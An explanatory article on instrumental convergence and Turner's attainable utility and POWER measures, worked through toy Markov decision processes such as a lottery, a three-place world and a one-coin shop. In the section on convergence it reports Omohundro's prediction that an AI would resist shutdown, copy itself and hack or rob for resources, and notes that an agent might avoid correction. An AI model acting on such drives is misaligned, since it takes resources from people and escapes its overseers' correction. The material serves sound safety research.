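# Trade-offs between goals that draw on the same resources

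## What does it mean for one resource to serve several goals?

Money, time, energy and freedom of movement are general-purpose resources, which means that an agent (any person or machine that acts to bring something about) can use them for many different goals. They are also limited, so an agent that uses them for one goal has less for the others. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study this trade-off because of a prediction, made nearly two decades ago, that a sufficiently capable AI system would gather resources and power no matter what its goal was. The prediction is based on the usefulness of resources for almost every goal. It is less clear whether the prediction still holds once the agent starts to use those resources.

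Winning the lottery makes almost any goal easier to reach, whether that is travelling, retiring early, paying for a friend's operation or putting a child through university. If the winner then puts most of the money into a majority stake in a logging company, running a logging business becomes easier and nearly every other goal becomes harder, although the winner is about as rich on paper as before. If the company fails two months later, the winner loses both the logging business and the money that could have gone towards the other goals.

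### The lottery winner as a small model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, can describe such cases precisely. It models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state. The lottery story needs only four states: Wages, Cash, Timber and Travel. In Wages, a person lives on a salary and can either carry on as before or save hard. Each year of hard saving has a one-in-ten chance of leading to Cash. In Cash, the person has a large sum and can keep it, buy the logging company (which leads to Timber) or set off on a life of travel (which leads to Travel). As a deliberate simplification, nobody in Timber or Travel can get the money back, and nobody in Cash returns to Wages. A lottery win comes from outside the model and moves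 the person from Wages to Cash at once.

So far there are no goals in the model. A reward function supplies one by attaching a number to each state. Under the timber goal, for example, every year in Timber earns 1 and every year elsewhere earns 0. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agent weighs them with a discount rate, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies reward for each step of delay; an agent with γ near 1 is patient. The optimal value of a state, V\*, is the most discounted reward that any policy could obtain from there:

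V\*(s) = max over policies of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s

Here R is the reward function, E is the average over chance events, and s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through.

With γ = 0.9, someone with the timber goal who already owns the company collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Someone in Cash earns nothing this year and buys the company for the next, so the value there is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Someone in Wages has to save before buying, so the value v satisfies v = 0.9 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × v), which gives about 4.3. Someone in Travel has no way back, so the value there is 0. The same arithmetic gives the values for three other goals (to travel, to keep a pile of cash, and to go on working for wages).

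| State | Timber goal | Travel goal | Cash goal | Wages goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Cash | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Timber | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Winning the lottery moves the agent from the first row to the second and more than doubles the value for three of the four goals. Buying the company moves it from the second row to the third, which adds one point for the timber goal and removes all value for the travel and cash goals. An action has an opportunity cost when it makes an agent more able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another, and these costs occur in any MDP where the agent has a real choice.

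Patience affects how the two moves compare. With γ = 0.5, the timber goal is worth 1 in Cash and 2 in Timber, so an impatient agent loses half the value by being one step away. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 99 and 100. For a very patient agent, holding the money is almost as good as having already spent it on any one of the goals it can still reach.

### Attainable utility

Each number in the table is an attainable utility, which is how well an agent could do at a given goal from its current position. The term comes from Alex Turner, an AI researcher who developed the idea under the name TurnTrout in *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated posts published in 2019 and 2020. His doctoral thesis at Oregon State University, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the formal work.

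Turner began with the problem that designers cannot list every kind of damage a machine should avoid. Nobody thinks to penalise a robot for kicking a credit card under the fridge, for example. The obvious remedy is to penalise the machine for changing the world too much, but that requires deciding which changes count. In the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, a post in the series, Turner complained that earlier writers had focused on objects, such as vases that a robot should not break, when people want the machine to leave them able to get what they want. He therefore proposed to measure an event's impact on an agent by how much it changes that agent's attainable utility.

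One reader objected with the example of a taxi driver, whose plans for the next half hour change completely when a passenger names an address. The reader thought that this deserved the word "impact" if anything did. Turner replied that a driver who is indifferent between destinations has learned something but can still get what he wants exactly as well as before. The disagreement is partly about the word "impact", but it also shows that attainable utility leaves out any change in what an agent will do that doesn't affect how well it can achieve its goals.

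The optimal value is also an idealisation, because it assumes that the agent finds the best policy. A person's sense of what is attainable depends on their beliefs and skills. For example, ore in the hills doesn't help a settler whose tools can't reach it.

A single attainable utility concerns one goal. A row of the table, extended to every possible goal, describes a situation, and Turner calls this collection of attainable utilities the attainable utility landscape. People often judge situations this way without knowing the term. Settlers choosing a site ask how clean the water is, how fertile the soil is and how near the trade goods are. Each question is about how well they could do at some goal if they lived there. If farming the land fouls the river, one attainable utility rises and another falls. Turner measures an agent's general ability with a suitably normalised average of attainable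 utilities across the goals, which he calls POWER.

For a large class of models, such a description preserves the facts about the place as well as their usefulness. Turner proved that in a finite MDP without chance events, the optimal values for all reward functions contain the same information as the map of which states lead to which, and that as many reward functions as there are states are enough to rebuild the map. The small table helps show why, even though it includes a chance event. The 0 for the travel goal in the Timber row means that no route leads from Timber to Travel. The 9 in the Cash row, where 10 is the maximum, means that Travel is one step away.

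### Changes that matter to everyone and changes that matter to some

If impact is a change in attainable utility, events differ in how many goals they affect. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late but little to other people. He calls a change a value impact if it matters only to agents with particular goals, and an objective impact if it matters to agents with nearly any goal. He imagines robots who care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into worthless blocks of obsidian, the robots would be devastated, but a human visitor would hardly care. If an asteroid struck the Earth, humans and robots living there would both lose nearly everything, since the robots couldn't collect pebbles after being destroyed.

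In the lottery model, closing the route from Cash to Travel would be a value impact because it would lower only the figures for the travel goal. The lottery win and the purchase of the logging company both come close to objective impacts. The purchase changes the prospects of every goal that still had any in Cash, improving them for one goal and worsening them for the rest. The label depends on how widely an event matters, not on whether it helps or harms.

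An event can matter "objectively" in Turner's sense without mattering everywhere or to every conceivable agent. A pebble robot on its own planet can ignore the asteroid, and an agent that ranks all outcomes equally loses nothing in any disaster, though Turner sets such agents aside as contrived. Turner had also offered cash as an example of something useful to agents in general, but a reader's comment under *Value Impact*, the opening post on the subject, raises the more awkward objection that cash is useless in an economy where people trade pebbles for pebbles. Unlike staying alive, which helps an agent almost anywhere, money helps only where others accept it. The objection is fair, and it suggests that any claim about what "most goals" favour has to specify the surroundings as well as the goals.

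### The instrumental convergence thesis

The prediction about capable machines is called instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for the sake of something else.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The conference text (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. He wrote that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

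In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation from March 2008, Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot plays no more games once someone switches it off, so being switched off scores very low by the robot's own standard. He named the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and argued that an agent can achieve almost any goal better with more of them. This reasoning does not assume that the agent is malicious or loves power. A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), gives more everyday examples. The chess robot could use computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has a motive to hack computers and rob banks.

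In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the thesis and worded it more cautiously. He held that several instrumental values would, if attained, raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, protecting one's present goals from alteration, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. His resources are much the same as Omohundro's: time, space, matter and free energy. Unlike cash, none of these depends on a local economy, but their usefulness still depends on the agent's surroundings, because the agent needs mature technology to convert them to almost any use.

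Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return every year to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. Bostrom paired the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An observer therefore cannot infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, but convergence still offers a way to anticipate some of its behaviour.

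He also said explicitly that acquiring and keeping the means to a goal takes resources. An agent that cannot easily collect or convert resources may not benefit from trying to get more of them, and one that can rely on expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. His best example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Its intelligence helped it find the rock, but afterwards the brain tissue was more useful as food.

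A resource can help with most goals even though using it hurts many of them, as the larva's brain shows. This is a recurring difficulty in predicting what an agent with an unknown goal will do. In the lottery model, three of the four goals call for saving, so an observer who meets a person in Wages without knowing their goal has good reason to expect them to save. Once the person reaches Cash, those three goals call for three different moves, so the observer has to guess which one they will make.

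Bostrom conceded that an observer can predict that the agent will pursue the convergent values and use them to realise its final goals, but not which specific actions it will take. Those actions may be what matters to anyone else who depends on the same matter and energy. Turner's dissertation covers how pursuing one goal affects an agent's ability to pursue others, and includes theorems on when most objectives favour gaining power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study what can be predicted about an agent's choices. He found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards certain kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance.

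## Does every choice set back some goal?

In the lottery model, buying the logging company ruined the travel goal because nobody could get the money back. Most choices do less damage, and some seem to set back no goal at all. Turner concluded that a world without opportunity cost could exist, but that it would be trivial because the agent in it would never have a choice. His theorem covers deterministic MDPs, those without chance events. In such a world, opportunity cost exists exactly when at least one state offers the agent more than one possible future.

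### Possible futures as visit distributions

In a deterministic MDP, the starting state and the policy determine everything that happens afterwards. If there are finitely many states, the agent first follows a path on which no state repeats and then repeats a cycle for ever (staying in one state counts as a cycle). *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) describes each such future by its visit distribution, the discounted count of how often the agent visits each state. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. An agent that passes through one state, then another, and then stays in a third for ever has counts of 1, γ and γ²/(1 − γ), which are 1, 0.9 and 8.1 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) explains more plainly that visit distributions basically correspond to the trajectories an agent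 could bring about from a given state.

The three counts add up to 10. So do the counts for any other future at this discount rate, because the total is always 1/(1 − γ). The agent has, in effect, a fixed budget of discounted time, and whatever it spends in one state it cannot spend in another. To find what a future is worth for a given goal, one multiplies each state's count by the reward there and adds up the results. The optimal value is the best total available:

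V\*(s) = max over f in F(s) of [f(s₁)R(s₁) + f(s₂)R(s₂) + …]

Here F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s, and s₁, s₂ and so on now denote all the states of the world. This is the same V\* as before, with the maximum taken over futures instead of policies.

A world with three places makes a convenient example. A centre lies between a green end and a purple end. An agent at the centre has to move to one end or the other, and an agent at an end can stay there or go back to the centre. With γ = 0.9, four futures are open from the centre:

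| Future | Time at centre | Time at green end | Time at purple end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to green and stay | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Go to purple and stay | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Go back and forth between centre and green | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Go back and forth between centre and purple | 5.3 | 0 | 4.7 |

The green goal gives a reward of 1 for each step at the green end and nothing elsewhere. Its attainable utility from the centre is therefore 9, the largest number in the green column. The purple goal works the same way at the other end, and its attainable utility from the centre is also 9.

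An agent can lose a possible future without any goal suffering. Suppose a world has only two rooms, and the agent can stay in either or walk through the door between them. Starting in the first room, walking back and forth forever is only a mixture of staying there and moving to the second room for good, so no goal makes it strictly better than both. Turner compares such futures to taking half chocolate and half bananas, because taking only the better one is at least as good, whatever value someone puts on each. If the door became one-way, from the first room to the second, an agent still in the first room would lose a future, but none of its attainable utilities would fall. This does not show that an agent can choose between two different next states without setting back some goal.

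### Why a choice between two states always costs some goal

Turner said only that the formal definition behind his theorem is straightforward. One natural version compares two states, x and y, that the agent could move to next. The choice between them has an opportunity cost if x would leave the agent better placed for one goal and y would leave it better placed for another.

Comparing the agent's position before and after a move would make the theorem false. In a world with two states, suppose the agent has to alternate between them forever. With γ = 0.9, a goal that rewards one of these states has a value of 5.3 when the agent is there and 4.7 when it is in the other. Every move would then raise the value of one goal and lower the value of another, even though the agent never has a choice.

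The proof compares the possible next states. If every state has only one possible future, the agent never has two next states to choose between, so there is no opportunity cost. Now suppose that some state has two different futures, which are the same up to some point and then split, one going to x and the other to y. Let v be the attainable utility in x of a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step in x and 0 elsewhere, so v is at least 1. From y, the agent earns nothing until it reaches x. The attainable utility in y is therefore γᵈv if reaching x takes d steps, or 0 if the agent can't reach it, and both are less than v. By the same argument, a goal that rewards only y has a higher attainable utility in y than in x. Whichever way the agent goes, it sets back a goal that the other way would have favoured.

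An agent can visit a state more by starting there than by starting anywhere else. Turner used this same fact to prove that each state has at least one visit distribution that no other state shares.

A choice between two actions still sets back some goal when their outcomes depend on chance. Given any list of numbers V(s), one for each state, there is a reward function whose optimal values are exactly those numbers. It is R(s) = V(s) minus γ times the highest average of V that the agent can get at the next step. If one action leads to the states with probabilities p(s) and another with different probabilities q(s), then setting V(s) = p(s) − q(s) makes the first action better, because its average V is higher by the sum of (p(s) − q(s))², which is positive. Reversing the sign of V gives a goal for which the second action is better.

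These proofs use some very strange goals. A walker who takes the left-hand path round a pond sets back the goal of standing on the right-hand path, but probably nobody has that goal. The theorem guarantees that some conceivable goal is set back, but doesn't establish by how much or whether anyone cares about it. An agent whose goal has a value of 10 at either end of the three-place world gives up nothing by picking one end over the other.

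Exact indifference of this kind is rare among reward functions, however. Turner proved that if the rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, two different states have different optimal values with probability 1, though the difference may be tiny. He also showed that optimal values change continuously with the rewards, so goals close to the contrived ones in the proof are set back too.

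In his dissertation, Turner proved a related result about whole policies. He measured the share of a goal's attainable value that a policy loses, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. For any goal and its reverse (the goal that penalises whatever the original rewards), the shares that a policy loses add up to 1, so every policy, even a compromise, loses at least half on one of them. This applies whenever the starting state has more than one visit distribution and the agent is neither infinitely patient nor wholly impatient. Real goals, however, seldom come paired with their exact opposites.

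### When the agent can turn back

Going from the centre to the green end of the three-place world raises the value of the green goal from 9 to 10, because the agent has reached that goal. It lowers the value of the purple goal from 9 to 8.1, because the agent must now go back through the centre to reach the purple end. The agent can reach all three places from anywhere, so a list of the places it can still reach would not show this loss.

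For any γ, the purple goal is worth γ/(1 − γ) from the centre and γ²/(1 − γ) from the green end. The difference is γ, which is a share of 1 − γ of what the agent could have had:

| γ | Purple goal from the centre | Purple goal from the green end | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98.01 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 998.001 | 0.1% |

The loss itself rises towards 1, the reward for a single step, but the total at stake grows without limit. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested to Turner that an infinitely patient agent could, in a sense, be in more than one place at once.

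The same holds beyond this example. According to a bound in the dissertation, if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their optimal values differ by at most 1 for every goal. An agent whose moves are all easy to undo may still set back many goals, but each move sets back any one of them very little.

Turner also derived a limit on how much value an agent loses if it starts on the wrong goal and a supervisor corrects it later. Suppose the agent follows some policy for t steps and can then return to its starting state within k steps. If the supervisor can give it any policy at that point, the agent loses at most 1 − γ^(t+k) of the attainable value, whatever the right goal is. In the three-place world, an agent might go to the green end and learn on arrival that it should have gone to the purple one. With γ = 0.9, the step out and the step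 back lose it 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is exactly the bound. With γ = 0.99, the loss would be about 2%. Turner acknowledged that a supervisor with such complete control is unrealistic, and that the agent might try to avoid correction.

If the green end locks behind anyone who enters it, the green goal still rises from 9 to 10, but the purple goal falls from 9 to 0, or from 99 to 0 with γ = 0.99. The share lost is 100% at every discount rate above zero, because the agent can never reach the purple end, however long it waits. Correction does not help either. The dissertation describes an environment in which the agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start, and every policy there suffers the maximum loss on some goal, even if the correction comes after one step.

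### A shop with one coin

The three-place world has places but nothing to save or spend. A small shop adds a resource. It has five states: being broke, holding a coin, owning good A, owning good B and owning good C. The agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes. When broke, it can earn a coin in one step, and when it holds the coin, it can spend it on one of the three goods, which it then keeps for ever. It can never go back to an earlier state. Each of five goals gives a reward of 1 for every step in one of the states and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utilities are:

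| State | Stay broke | Hold the coin | Own A | Own B | Own C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Holding the coin | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Owning A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Owning B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Owning C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Earning the coin raises the values of owning A, B and C from 8.1 to 9, and that of holding the coin from 9 to 10. It harms only the goal of staying broke, whose value falls from 10 to 0. Buying A then raises the value of owning A from 9 to 10, but lowers the values of owning B and C from 9 to 0 and that of holding the coin from 10 to 0. The value of staying broke was already 0 before the purchase.

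Gaining the resource therefore helps four goals and hurts one, while spending it helps one and hurts three. The coin can buy any of the three goods, but buying one leaves the agent unable to get the other two. An agent that wants A first gains the coin and then spends it. Turner draws the same comparison with a consumer, who earns money in order to spend it.

When the agent earns the coin, the four goals that benefit gain 3.7 points in total, and the goal of staying broke loses 10. The simple average over the five goals therefore falls, even though most of them benefit. Any measure that averages over goals, as POWER does, depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as on how many goals benefit. The loss is so large because, under the rules, the agent can never be broke again. If it could throw the coin away, the value of staying broke would fall only from 10 to 9, and the average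 would rise. People can usually throw real money away.

The pattern also depends on what the agent buys. If good A were a machine that produced a new coin at every step, the agent could buy it and still get B and C, so the purchase would be another way of gaining resources. Earning the coin could also set back other goals, for example if it took forty years of work. The shop example leaves out both complications, so it shows only what usually happens when an agent gains something with many uses and then commits it to one of them.

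### Delay, irreversibility and using up a stock

Buying A in the shop greatly sets back the agent that wants B. Changing the rules one at a time shows that this is due to the shortage of coins as well as the purchase being final. In the versions of the shop where the agent can own several goods at once, the goal of owning B gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent has B, whatever else it has.

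| Rules of the shop | Value of owning B before buying A | Value of owning B after buying A |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, no refunds | 9 | 0 |
| One coin, with refunds | 9 | 8.1 |
| No refunds, but the agent can earn another coin | 9 | 8.1 |
| No refunds, but the agent starts with two coins | 9 | 9 |

With refunds, the agent can return A for its coin and then buy B, which puts B two steps away instead of one. B is also two steps away if the agent can earn another coin. In both cases, buying A only delays B by one step, which matters little to a patient agent. The figures match those for the purple goal in the three-place world.

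With two coins, the agent still can't undo the purchase of A, but B remains one step away and its value does not change. The theorem still applies, because an agent that had bought B first would already own it, and that goal would be worth 10. Buying A does reduce the value of goals that need both coins. Before the purchase, the goal of owning both B and C is worth 8.1, since the agent needs two steps to buy them. Afterward, the agent has only one coin left and the value of that goal is 0.

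An irreversible choice can also set back a goal without using up any resource, as at the locked green end, where the agent cannot go back. Using up a resource causes a lasting loss only if the agent cannot replace it, since a stock that refills imposes only a delay. Free energy is the clearest example on Omohundro's list of a resource that an agent cannot recover, because energy that has done work for one goal is no longer available for another.

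Delay can keep an agent from gathering a resource as well as from using it. Suppose a goal gives 0.8 for each step spent broke and 1 for each step spent owning A. With γ = 0.9, staying broke forever is worth 8, while earning the coin and buying A is worth 0.8 + 8.1 = 8.9, so the agent earns the coin. With γ = 0.7, staying broke is worth about 2.7 and buying A about 2.4, so the agent stays broke. Turner calls such a change in the best choice an optimal policy shift, and found that it can occur only where the agent can be made to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

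A choice that at first only delays other goals can later deprive them of resources. Before the logging company failed, the lottery winner could have sold the stake, so buying it had set back the other goals by little more than the time a sale would have taken. After the company failed, the winner could no longer sell the stake to fund them.

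## How is the effect on other goals measured?

The tables for the shop list a separate figure for every goal, which makes them hard to compare when there are more than a handful of goals. Turner worked with two summaries. POWER averages over goals to give a single number for how well an agent in a given state could do at goals in general. Attainable utility distance compares two states goal by goal and averages the sizes of the differences. The two can give very different results for the same event, because POWER can stay the same when some goals gain what others lose, while attainable utility distance counts both the gains and the losses as change.

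### POWER

Philosophers have many accounts of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, adopted the dispositional view, which holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An average of V\*(s) over many reward functions expresses this ability. A probability distribution over reward functions fixes which goals enter the average and how much each one counts. The definition is:

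POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R from the chosen distribution.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent receives whatever it does next. An agent that earns 1 at every later step collects γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns this total back into 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step, weighted by discounting, that the agent could secure from the next step onwards.

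POWER averages the best result for each goal taken separately. An agent can follow only one policy, so POWER does not describe what it could achieve for all the goals at once. For example, an agent holding the coin can buy only one of the shop's three goods, but all three count towards its POWER.

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average over chance events, to states with more POWER. The definition does not apply to an action in isolation.

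### The lowest and highest possible values

The simplest distribution gives each state an independent random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent with only one possible future has to take the rewards along it, which average 1/2. Turner proved that POWER is never lower than 1/2, and that for γ strictly between 0 and 1, only states with a single possible future have a POWER of exactly 1/2.

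At the other extreme, the best an agent can do is move immediately to the state with the highest reward and stay there. In a world with n states, the probability that every reward is below v is vⁿ, so the highest reward averages n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three and 5/6 for five. An agent achieves this maximum exactly when it can reach every state in one step with certainty and stay in any of them.

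Counting the states that the agent can reach in exactly t steps gives a tighter upper limit. In the shop, an agent that is broke can be in either of two states after one step and in any of five from the second step on. With γ = 0.9, the next step has a tenth of the weight and later steps have the rest, so POWER is at most 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 5/6, or about 0.817. The true value is slightly lower, at 0.809, because to get one of the goods the agent has to spend the next step holding the coin, even if staying broke for that step would give more reward.

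These figures for the shop, and those below, come from applying the published definitions to it. The shop example does not appear in the dissertation or the paper.

### The shop's POWER

If the shop's five original goals count equally and γ = 0.9, the results are:

| State | Average optimal value | Average reward in the state | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke | 8.66 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Holding the coin | 7.40 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
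| Owning A | 2.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Buying A lowers POWER. Earning the coin also lowers it, even though most of the goals benefit. A broke agent can already reach the coin and the goods, so having the coin saves it only one step, and that gain is smaller than the loss from no longer being able to stay broke.

The same imbalance affects every move that an agent can make with certainty. Suppose the agent can go from x to y in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Since going to y is one of its options at x, V\*(x) is at least R(x) + γV\*(y). The move can therefore raise V\* by at most (1 − γ)V\*(y), which is never more than 1, but it can lower V\* by as much as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at this discount rate. Earning the coin in the shop reaches both limits.

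A windfall can have a larger effect, because the agent could not have been certain of bringing it about in one step. In the lottery model, a year of hard saving leads to Cash only one time in ten. With equal weight on the model's four goals, winning the lottery raises POWER from 0.62 to 0.75 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, winning lowers POWER from 0.93 to 0.75, because a patient saver would have got the money anyway and a winner in this model can never return to living on wages.

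If the agent could throw the coin away, earning it would instead raise POWER from 0.94 to 1.00, the highest possible value for these goals. Turner and colleagues use "money is power" as one illustration of their definition. In the shop, at this discount rate, that is true only if the agent can throw the money away.

### Patience and POWER

With the original rules and five equal goals, the POWER of being broke is (2 + 3γ)/5, because staying broke and holding the coin take no extra time and each of the three goods takes one extra step. The POWER of holding the coin is 4/5 at every discount rate. The two are equal at γ = 2/3, so earning the coin raises the POWER of an agent less patient than that and lowers the POWER of a more patient one.

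As γ approaches 0, only the next step matters. In that limit, if moves are deterministic and rewards are independent and uniform, a state with k possible next states has a POWER of k/(k + 1), so the most POWER-seeking move is to the state with the most immediate options. Near γ = 1, long-run prospects matter most, and a state with few immediate options can have high POWER because of where they lead. Turner proved that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing above some value of γ.

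In the limit as γ approaches 1, if an agent can stay put, doing so is always a maximally POWER-seeking action. Whatever the agent could do from a neighbouring state, it can also do from its present state by going there first, and an infinitely patient agent loses nothing by the delay. Such an agent can therefore never expect its own action to increase its POWER. If every state can be reached from every other, no move reduces its POWER either, so POWER is the same in every state.

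The shop approaches this condition if the agent can return goods to get the coin back and can also throw the coin away. With γ = 0.9, POWER is then 0.94 when the agent is broke, 1.00 when it has the coin, and 0.94 when it owns A. All three values approach 1 as γ rises.

In this limit, POWER differs from what people ordinarily mean by power. Most people would say that a pauper who becomes rich after forty years of work has gained power. But if the pauper was infinitely patient and certain to succeed, the pauper's POWER included the fortune from the start, because POWER measures what an agent could eventually bring about. Whether gaining a resource counts as gaining POWER therefore depends on how patient the agent is.

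### Attainable utility distance

POWER gives each state a score of its own, so two states can have the same POWER and still suit quite different goals. Attainable utility distance compares them goal by goal before averaging:

d(x, y) = E[|V\*(x) − V\*(y)|]

E is again the average over reward functions. For an action with uncertain results, Turner replaces each V\* with its average over the states the action might lead to. He proved that when the rewards have a continuous distribution, the measure behaves like a distance: it is the same in both directions, it is 0 only between a state and itself, and going through a third state is never shorter than going directly.

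The distance between two states is at least as large as the change in average optimal value between them. Let D be V\*(y) − V\*(x) for a given goal:

1. For every goal, |D| ≥ D and |D| ≥ −D.
2. Averaging over goals preserves both inequalities, so E[|D|] ≥ |E[D]|.

Separating the goals that gain from those that lose shows how large the gap can be. Let G be the average gain, counting 0 for any goal that does not gain, and let L be the average loss, counted in the same way. Each goal's absolute change is its gain plus its loss, one of which is always 0, and its net change is its gain minus its loss. Averaging gives:

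distance = G + L

net change in average optimal value = G − L

This split follows directly from the definition, though Turner did not state it. The first two rows below apply it to the shop with five equal goals and γ = 0.9. The third row concerns an agent that owns A when someone swaps it for B.

| Event | Average gain | Average loss | Distance | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning the coin | 0.74 | 2.00 | 2.74 | −1.26 |
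| Buying A | 0.20 | 5.60 | 5.80 | −5.40 |
| A swapped for B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

POWER is 0.20 both before and after the swap, so an observer who watched only POWER would see no change, even though an agent that wanted A would have lost everything. But the distance between owning A and owning B is larger than the distance between being broke and holding the coin, because the swap moves the whole value of one goal to another.

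When all the goals that change move in the same direction, the distance equals the size of the net change. When some gain and others lose, the distance is larger than the net change by twice the smaller of G and L. For earning the coin, this excess is 2.74 − 1.26 = 1.48, which is twice the average gain of 0.74. The excess therefore measures how much the event shifts ability between goals rather than raising or lowering it overall. For buying A, the excess is only 0.40 because nearly all of the change is loss.

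Every state in this example has the same average reward of 0.2, so the R(s) terms in POWER cancel and the change in POWER is the net change divided by 9. For example, earning the coin lowers POWER by 1.26/9 = 0.14. When some states have higher average rewards than others, POWER and average optimal value can rank states slightly differently.

Distances also tend to grow with patience, up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The scaled distance between being broke and holding the coin is 0.274 with γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.2 as γ approaches 1. The gains consist only of saved time, so their contribution to the scaled distance shrinks to zero in that limit, leaving only the permanent loss of the chance to stay broke.

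### Which goals count

Changing the weights on the goals can reverse any of these comparisons. If the only goal in the distribution is to own A, then owning A has a POWER of 1, the maximum, even though the agent then has no choices left. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a state that the agent can never leave, which still has maximal POWER under a suitable distribution.

Smaller changes to the weights can also reverse the result. If γ = 0.9 and the other four goals share the remaining weight equally, earning the coin raises POWER when the goal of staying broke has a weight below about 7% and lowers it when the weight is higher. The original figures gave this goal a weight of 20%, which is probably far too high as a description of what people want. Someone who thinks almost nobody wants to stay broke can keep the definition of POWER and still conclude that earning the coin increases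 it.

The measured effect also depends on how goals assign rewards across the states. The five original goals reward only one state each. If each state's reward is instead drawn independently from a uniform distribution, a typical goal gives every state some reward, so an agent that loses its favourite option falls back on one that is only somewhat worse. The POWER of being broke is then 2/3 + (γ + γ²)/12.

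| Goals and discount rate | Broke | Holding the coin | Owning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal goals, γ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Five equal goals, γ = 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Five equal goals, γ near 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Uniform rewards, γ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Uniform rewards, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Uniform rewards, γ near 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Buying A lowers POWER in every row. Earning the coin raises POWER for impatient agents and lowers it for patient ones, but hardly changes it under uniform rewards with γ = 0.9.

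POWER under uniform rewards depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If good C came in ten colours and the model listed each as a separate state, an agent holding the coin would choose among thirteen states instead of four. Its POWER would rise from 0.80 to 13/14, or about 0.93, though the added options would only be different colours of the same good.

The average also depends on how each goal's rewards are scaled. Multiplying all of a goal's rewards by the same positive number does not change the best policy, but it changes how much the goal contributes to the average. If staying broke earned 0.1 per step instead of 1, every agent in the shop would behave as before, but the POWER of being broke would fall from 0.94 to 0.76, and earning the coin would now raise it to 0.80. An agent's behaviour does not show which scale is right, so limiting all rewards to the range from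 0 to 1 is a convention.

Turner did show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, moving a share p of the probability from some goals to others changes the POWER of any state by at most p. Taking the 20% weight away from the goal of staying broke and sharing it among the other four raises the POWER of holding the coin from 0.80 to 1.00, the most this bound allows. Two people who nearly agree on how likely each goal is will therefore get nearly the same figures.

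Some states are a small distance apart whatever the goals. If the agent must move from either of two states to the same third state, the two differ only in the reward for the first step, so their distance is at most 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. But without agreed weights, an observer often cannot rank two states, because each is better for some goals.

### Comparison with empowerment

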